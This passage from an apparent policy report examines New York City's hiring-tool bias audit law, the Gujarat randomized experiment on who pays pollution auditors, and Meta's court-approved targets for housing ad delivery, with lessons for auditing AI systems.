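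According to CDIA, a trade association, the original bill would have banned the sale of unaudited tools, which would have put the duty on vendors. The final law puts it on employers. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) attributes this mainly to the limits of the city's authority, since few vendors are based there. It also found that vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition. Civil society groups wanted the phrase "substantially assist" removed because they expected employers to use it to declare themselves exempt, but it stayed in the law.

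The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. However, the company that needs the audit still normally chooses and pays the auditor. Researchers tested this arrangement in the Gujarat experiment described in the next section.

Employers must publish a summary of the results on their website, including the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the share of each group that the tool favoured, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. They don't have to send the summary to the city. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process "if available", but under the department's rule employers don't have to provide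 one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates the requirement when it describes a right to opt out.

Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so it is unclear how much a large employer could owe.

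The law also sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.30 can publish the figure, keep using the tool, and still comply. Other agencies, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforce the separate laws that prohibit discrimination in hiring.

### Calculating the ratio

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to calculate the impact ratio with a tool that screens 100 men and 100 women. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

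That is the threshold in the *four-fifths rule*, a guideline that federal agencies have long used. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can still defend its test by showing that the test measures what the job requires, and meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that an employer will win a discrimination case.

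With 200 applicants, the ratio is also very imprecise. If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, it would be 0.78. To see how much chance could matter, treat these applicants as a random sample of the people who might have applied. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

Taking 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.8 and converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.59 to 1.09. These results are consistent with a tool that badly disadvantages women or one that slightly favours them. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.73 to 0.88, so it would still be unclear whether the tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8. The city doesn't require auditors to report an interval.

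The problem is worse for smaller groups. Auditors must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations, and some contain very few people. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the number of people in that category and their selection rate, and explain the omission. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without a ratio.

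Then there are applicants who don't state their sex or race. The calculation leaves them out, though the tool still screened them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much they could change the result. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* applicants of unknown group might all belong to it, then

s / (n + x) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the example also included 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be between 40/120, if none of them advanced, and 60/120, if all of them did, so the ratio would be between 0.67 and 1. Knowing how many of the 20 advanced would narrow that range considerably, but the auditor only has to publish how many applicants of unknown sex there were.

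When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers may use the scores very differently. For example, if 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, the published audit would show a reassuring ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of those are men, women are interviewed at a third of the rate of men.

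### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying about five months after the law took effect. They had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any errors. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

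Of the 391 employers, 267 were hiring in the city at the time. Among those, the students found 14 audit reports (about 5%) and 12 notices (about 4%). Both figures are very low for a city where surveys suggest that AI hiring software is common.

An employer with no audit on its website may still be complying with the law, so these findings don't show that 95% of employers were breaking it. The employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" anyone. It may never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have seen the results and chosen not to publish them. It may also have published them somewhere a student couldn't find in half an hour, and the law allows it to send notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but can't tell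 which of the others are in breach.

This affects enforcement as well as research. Before the department can act on a missing audit, it has to prove that the employer was required to have one, and the evidence for that is inside the employer's own hiring process. Applicants are in an even worse position because, although they can complain to the department, they usually don't know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

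Employers also have a good reason not to publish audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC bring a discrimination case, which Wright and colleagues note could cost much more than the maximum fine for failing to publish. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client to treat its software as exempt.

Of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. This result is hard to interpret because either the tools may have little bias or employers with bad ratios may not have published them.

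### Trouble getting the data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023. Most liked the law's aim but did not think the law was working. The interviewees aren't a representative sample, since they had agreed to talk and some make their living from audits, but they could see problems that don't appear in published reports.

Audits were difficult partly because the law puts the duty on employers, while vendors often hold the data. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and said they had to be aggressive to get what the audit needed. Two others said that non-disclosure agreements between vendors and their clients had blocked access. An employer willing to comply may therefore depend on a vendor that has no duty to help.

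Other data didn't exist. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. Auditors said that people in their field often guessed applicants' demographics from their names, although the city's rules prohibit it. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. If the real applicants were 80 men and 20 women, and 40 men and 8 women advanced, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.8. Assuming 50 applicants of each sex would lower the calculated ratio to 0.2.

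Auditors who did get data could largely choose which of it to use. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but the department's guidance would have done little to prevent it. Some early audits were not independent because employers had them done in-house. Those employers reasoned that another department of the same company was independent enough, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's ban on auditors who work for the employer.

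The interviews also contain the best evidence that the law did some good. Several auditors said the law gave clients a reason to improve how they managed data and AI generally. One said audits left companies with a single document describing a system, which let staff outside the technical team take part in decisions about it. None of this shows that employers treated any applicant more fairly.

### What the published audits contain

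Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who hadn't saved the first could no longer compare them.

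In 83% of the audits, at least some applicants' sex or race was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The researchers applied the formula above wherever they could and found that 70% of the impact ratios might actually be below 0.8. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the same group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Many of the reassuring ratios could therefore change if the auditors knew every applicant's sex and race, but neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

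Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when an employer doesn't have enough records for a "statistically significant" audit, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. In some audits based on test data, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results provided no information about the hiring tool.

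Audits based on real records had a different weakness, because vendors can pool data from many employers. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If an employer adds 200 applicants to a pool of 100,000, then sets an unusually high cut-off and rejects most of its Black applicants, the pooled ratio will barely move and the audit on its website will look fine. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include the same underlying results, which pooling would allow. Applicants could not tell how much of the data came from the employer they were applying to.

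Auditors also calculated impact ratios inconsistently. Under the city's definition, the ratio cannot exceed 1 because the denominator is always the most selected group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, while the earlier study found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The figures differ mostly because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. An audit with 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, has a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio. An employer can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios are acceptable even when the audit shows possible adverse impact. The law sets no standard, so some auditors made up their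 own. One declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest summary is Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the HireVue audits with matching results. The firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper reports the same central findings.

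The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 line posing as people with a problem under the law, 75% of the calls were sent to the wrong place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the small number of complaints is weak support for that view because so many test calls were misdirected.

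The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The department had not used its workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help, which it could have done.

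These were only possible breaches, and a single company could account for several. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from research by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore covered only employers that had made some effort to comply and left out the much larger number that had published nothing.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but Timko and Schmidt report that it allows proactive enforcement. The department's response supports Timko and Schmidt's reading, because it blamed limited resources rather than limited powers. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of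 the tools. But it declined to look for breaches beyond those in complaints, to find out why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller found.

The department became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists actions against delivery apps and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the actions it lists, up to April, was under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026),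 the City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### How to amend the law

More enforcement would help, but it would fix only one of the law's four main failures. Even with unlimited time, inspectors would still have to accept an audit that pools data from several employers and doesn't show an individual employer's results. They also couldn't act on an impact ratio of 0.30, because the law sets no minimum.

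The law's most basic failure is its scope, since an employer that exempts itself avoids every other duty. The council could drop the test of how much weight a tool's score carries and cover any tool that helps decide who advances. Employers would object, with some reason, that they would have to audit tools that hardly affect anyone's chances. A less burdensome amendment would keep the test but require larger employers to file a signed statement each year, naming the hiring tools they use and explaining why any are exempt. That would largely end null compliance, because a missing statement would itself be a breach and the department could check a suspicious one against the employer's records.

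Missing inputs need a different remedy. New York can't easily regulate a vendor in California, but it can forbid local employers to use a tool unless the vendor gives auditors the data they need. It could also require auditors to publish each employer's own results beside the pooled ones, use the cut-offs employers actually apply, and report how many applicants of unknown sex or race advanced. Applicants could still decline to state their race, so some uncertainty would remain, but the published range would at least show it. Where an employer has too few records, auditors could submit realistic test applications, as in the fairness experiments described earlier, instead of generating random scores.

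To improve enforcement, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public repository and register them before using a tool. This would save researchers hundreds of hours and let the department see whose audit had expired. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but with a register the department could ask them. The council could also make fines predictable by defining a violation as one tool used for one day, or it could let applicants sue, which they currently can't do under this law.

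The missing pass mark is the hardest to fix, because lawmakers would have to decide how to account for chance variation. If they set a minimum ratio of 0.8 and ignored sample size, the result for one woman could put an employer in the 200-applicant example in violation. If they required 95% confidence that the true ratio was below 0.8 before finding a violation, many biased tools would pass. Even the earlier hypothetical tool with a ratio of 0.70 would pass, because its interval is about 0.60 to 0.82. A compromise would be to require employers to investigate any ratio below 0.8 and show that the tool measures something the job requires, and to penalize only those that fail to do so.

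That would copy the approach of federal civil rights law, which has become less dependable. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, describes the Trump administration as attacking disparate-impact protections. Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of a bad audit to other laws, so weakening those laws weakens it too.

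A pass mark would give employers with bad results an even stronger reason to claim an exemption or choose flattering data. If the council added one before fixing the law's scope and the audit inputs, the published ratios would probably improve even if hiring did not.

### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois regulates the discrimination itself. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An employer there can't satisfy the law by publishing a bad audit result, but someone still has to discover and prove the discrimination, which New York's experience suggests can be hard without good records.

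Colorado legislators tried to combine the two approaches in a 2024 AI law, separate from the state's 2021 insurance statute. The law required companies using AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to complete an impact assessment every year. It also put duties on developers, which New York City's law does not. The assessments didn't require an independent auditor, and companies didn't have to publish them, though the state attorney general could demand them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start, and with it the first required assessments, from February to 30 June 2026. Negotiations over a rewrite continued after that, so the 2024 text may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

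## An experiment in Gujarat on who pays the auditor

Most audit mandates, unlike Colorado's 2024 law, require an outside auditor. The audited company usually chooses and pays that auditor, as employers do in New York City and platforms do under the Digital Services Act. AI companies generally pick their own safety auditors too. It is hard to show that this arrangement makes auditors lenient, because usually nobody else knows what an honest audit would have found.

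Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided that problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. They changed the rules for choosing and paying auditors at a random half of the plants, sent a second team to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and checked whether the plants polluted less. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI audits.

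### Audits that cost less than the tests

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the Digital Services Act. The board could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

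Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Audit prices supported their claim. A full audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) to carry out. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

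Because the board did little with the reports, manufacturers sued to have the requirement scrapped. According to a 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the court ruled against them in 2010 and told the board to use the data instead of letting it "collect dust in the archives".

### Four changes at once

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to this kind of audit. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 233 came under new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones.

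Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not where or when.

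In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on a common scale. One pollutant was biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much oxygen the wastewater will use up in a river. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre. At plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, backchecks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. If an auditor reported 28 for a plant whose true level was 191, Δ would be (28 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8.

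The researchers averaged these scores separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in chimney gases. An auditor who wants a plant to appear compliant without attracting attention would report a figure slightly below the legal limit. The table shows how many readings were between 75% and 100% of that limit.

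| | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the backchecks found that 59% did. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor has no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so some had probably skipped the measurement and written down a number below the limit.

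Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms taking over the work.

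About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. For oxygen demand, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

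The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Plants seem to have responded to the penalties they expected rather than to the legal limit. According to its enforcement records, the board threatened closure or ordered a disconnection in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

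A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and the average is sensitive to them. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine. They estimated that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, but called those numbers "far from definitive".

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to who paid the auditor, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but other things could have changed that year. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, those known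 for leniency would still get more business.

The new rules also did not stop plants from avoiding audits altogether. Each year, between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no report, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Some employers in New York similarly publish nothing, and assigning auditors would not solve that problem.

The board adopted much of the package. 3ie (2019), a funder of development research that supported the study, reports that in 2012 the board's leadership approved random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and backchecks by academic auditors. The changes took effect in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with informing the reform. The experiment lasted only two years, though, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the teams doing the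 backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Where to send inspectors

The board also inspects plants itself. In a second experiment, run alongside the first, the same researchers doubled the rate of inspections at randomly chosen plants. (The pollution results above exclude those plants.) *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspected that the extra inspections went to the wrong places.

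When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got less than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But Duflo and colleagues found that the board had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

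Assigning auditors at random therefore helped, because it stopped plants from shopping for a lenient one, but choosing which plants to inspect at random worked poorly because it ignored what the board already knew. An AI regulator could recheck a random share of audits, so that any auditor's work might be checked, and send its own inspectors where complaints or odd results suggested a problem. But a new regulator with few complaints and no inspection history would have little to guide its choices, and at first might do no better than choosing at random.

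### A legal limit and a second reading

Two features of pollution made the experiment possible, and many AI harms lack one or both. The first was a legal limit on pollution, backed by penalties. About 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the study, so an honest report of heavy pollution could be expensive for a plant. New York's law sets no such limit on impact ratios. If the city assigned and paid the auditors, the published ratios would probably become more trustworthy, but hiring might not change.

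The second was a cheap repeat measurement. Hiring tools largely allow this, because a second analyst with the employer's records can recalculate an impact ratio cheaply. But that analyst should start from the full records, just as the engineering colleges took their own samples. Recalculating the ratio from the rows the first auditor picked would catch arithmetic errors, but not a selection that made the tool look better than it is.

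Audits of frontier AI companies are harder to repeat, though money may not be the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. If five companies each had a $500,000 audit every year, repeating one of the five at random would add about $100,000 a year per company, which is little for businesses of their size.

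Disagreement between auditors is harder to interpret for AI models than for chimneys, where two teams measuring the same emissions should get similar numbers. Two competent teams could honestly reach different conclusions about whether a model might help someone make a weapon. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more consistent.

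Copying Gujarat's accuracy pay could therefore backfire. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, their safest course would be to run familiar tests and leave out unusual findings. Accuracy pay is better suited to facts that someone can check, such as whether a company ran the tests it reported or whether its logs are complete. Overall judgements of risk instead need another expert to examine the reasoning.

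### What AI regulators could copy

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other fields, including nursing homes. For children's products, organic food and company accounts, the audited business chose and paid a private auditor. For AI, Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. They cite the Gujarat experiment as support, but describe the pool that paid its auditors as government money. The experiment's researchers had actually raised that money for the study, so the experiment doesn't show how to fund such a pool permanently.

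Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI, list several ways to fund audits: a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, insurers, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend one, but say there should be progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. A levy seems closest to the Gujarat pool, since companies would still bear the cost but couldn't withhold the fee from a critical auditor. Insurers are a weaker choice. They have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk, as Brundage and colleagues point out, but some are starting to exclude AI harms from their policies, which leaves them little reason to pay for audits that look for those harms.

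The paper proposes four levels of audit. At the third, which it describes as not yet feasible, the auditor's pay would have to come from a source other than the company. Waiting until then to change who pays seems needlessly slow. The third level needs technology that is still in development, but paying auditors a flat fee from a central fund does not, and Gujarat did this for simple audits of textile plants.

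Both papers also support accreditation, a formal check that auditors are qualified. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and the evidence that it improves quality is mixed. They would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with extra credentials for specialities such as biosecurity. Accreditation would help clients and regulators find competent auditors. It would do less to keep auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified and the same firms reported differently when the rules changed.

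For that reason, the proposals for oversight may matter more. Both papers model this oversight on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, which had paid its auditor for consulting as well as audits. An AI version could set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke accreditation. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much like a Gujarat backcheck. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that the accounting board's inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market, even though companies still choose and pay their auditors.

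Random assignment would be the hardest part of the experiment to copy for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all doing much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees evaluating the safety of frontier models, and these organisations have different skills. New auditors also need time to understand a complicated company, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A regulator might therefore draw at random from a short list of qualified teams and keep each one in place for two or three years.

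An overseer with a small budget could start by requiring auditors to disclose their fees and hours. In Gujarat, anyone who compared the price of an audit with the cost of the laboratory tests could have seen that something was wrong.

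## Meta's agreement to meet numerical targets for housing ads

AI systems have rarely been subject to a legal limit like the one used in Gujarat's pollution audits. One exception is the system that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to decide who sees housing ads in the United States. In January 2023 a federal court approved numerical targets for how closely the people who see these ads must match the people the advertiser was trying to reach.

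### Buying ads to test Facebook

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as all adults in one city. Facebook then decides which of those people see it. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, showed that advertisers could exclude Black users from housing ads at the first step. The second step was harder to study because it happens inside Facebook's systems.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues studied Facebook's ad delivery by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They targeted the same audience with different ads and used Facebook's reports to advertisers to see who received each one. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so they had to devise their own way to measure it.

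An ad's budget alone could skew its audience by gender. Audiences for identical ads were over 55% men when the budget was very low and under 45% men when it was high, apparently because advertisers compete harder for women and ads with small budgets lose those auctions. Content had a larger effect. The audience could be over 80% men for bodybuilding ads and over 90% women for cosmetics ads.

To test whether users' clicks were causing this, the researchers made some images over 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still detect the picture. Facebook delivered the "male" and "female" squares to different audiences anyway, so its software was probably classifying the images and predicting who would be interested before anyone reacted.

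The same thing happened with real job and housing ads. With identical targeting, the audience for lumber job ads was as much as 90% male, while the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female. The audience for some housing ads was over 72% Black, and for others about 51%. Ali and colleagues' findings apply only to the ads they bought, not to housing ads in general.

Their study came out soon after the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019. Facebook had responded that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a role. HUD's case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The suit was the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States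 v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The researchers produced public evidence on the point Facebook disputed, but HUD had already started the case with a complaint in 2018.

In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook had already agreed to remove targeting options related to protected traits and modify a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit in which the modified tool still produced biased audiences. The 2022 settlement ended the tool's use for housing ads and, unlike the 2019 settlement, regulated results as well as the options available to advertisers.

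### The targets

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta. The company faced more pressure from the deadline to agree on targets with the department by the end of 2022, later extended by nine days. If they missed it, the settlement would lapse and the case would go back to court.

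The targets limit the gap between two audiences. The *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The *actual audience* is the part of that group that sees the housing ad. Meta measures both in impressions (single displays of an ad), so a person who saw 300 ads in those 30 days counts three times as much towards the eligible audience as one who saw 100.

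Suppose 50% of the eligible audience are women but only 42% of viewers are, with both figures weighted this way. The gap, which the settlement calls "variance", is

½ × (|50 − 42| + |50 − 58|) = 8 percentage points

If Meta showed the ad 1,000 times, it would have to show it 80 more times to women and 80 fewer times to men to match the eligible audience. The calculation for race is the same but adds up the differences for four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

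An 8-point gap would not put Meta in breach, because the targets apply to the share of all housing ads that stay within 5 or 10 points. This ad would count towards the 10-point target and against the 5-point one. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which made up the vast majority:

| Maximum gap | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
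|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 points | 82.6% of ads | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5 points | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10 points | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5 points | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

The December 2023 targets then applied until the agreement ended. A second set, covering all ads with at least 300 impressions, was slightly lower.

These targets are precise but not especially strict. Even at the final stage, 19% of the larger ads could have a racial gap of more than 10 points, with no limit on how much more. If the eligible audience is half women and half men, a 10-point gap means women are shown an ad 40 times for every 60 times men are, an impact ratio of 0.67. The department agreed to the numbers after monthly meetings at which Meta reported how its new system was performing in tests, so the targets probably reflect what Meta thought it could achieve rather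 than an independent judgement of how much skew is acceptable.

### How Meta closes the gap

Meta's answer was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes how much an ad bids for each potential viewer. Imana and colleagues describe the process, which works roughly as follows:

1. The advertiser labels the ad as a housing ad. Meta also screens ads itself and refuses to run housing ads without the label.
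2. Meta takes a sample of the eligible audience, normally 6,000 people, and calculates each group's share of recent impressions.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta periodically measures who has seen it and calculates the gaps for sex and race.
4. When a new chance to show the ad comes up, a machine-learning program receives the latest gaps and a numerical summary of the potential viewer. It predicts whether raising or lowering the bid would shrink the gaps.
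5. Meta adjusts the bid and enters the ad in an auction against other ads for that viewer.

The ad with the highest total value wins the auction:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the viewer is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. In a made-up example, an advertiser bids 10 to show a particular woman an apartment ad with an action rate of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.10. The ad's total value is 0.30, so it loses to a rival ad at 0.33. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.34 and the apartment ad wins, even though Meta still predicts that she is unlikely to click.

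In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta report that the company's Variance Reduction System (VRS) significantly improved their fairness measure in live tests, and that Meta deployed the system for housing ads to all US users. Meta later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, which the court's targets did not cover.

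Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's ZIP code area. If the method gives someone a 62% chance of being Hispanic, Meta counts that person as Hispanic, because the figure is above its 50% threshold. If no group passes 50%, Meta leaves the person's impressions out of the race calculation.

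To protect privacy, Meta uses these estimates only in totals for groups of viewers and adds random noise to the totals, a technique called differential privacy. A true count of 100 Black viewers might become 94 or 107, which makes it hard to work out any individual's race from the results. The program that adjusts bids never receives a person's sex or race. But as *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out, if VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used sex and race directly.

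### What the reviewer could verify

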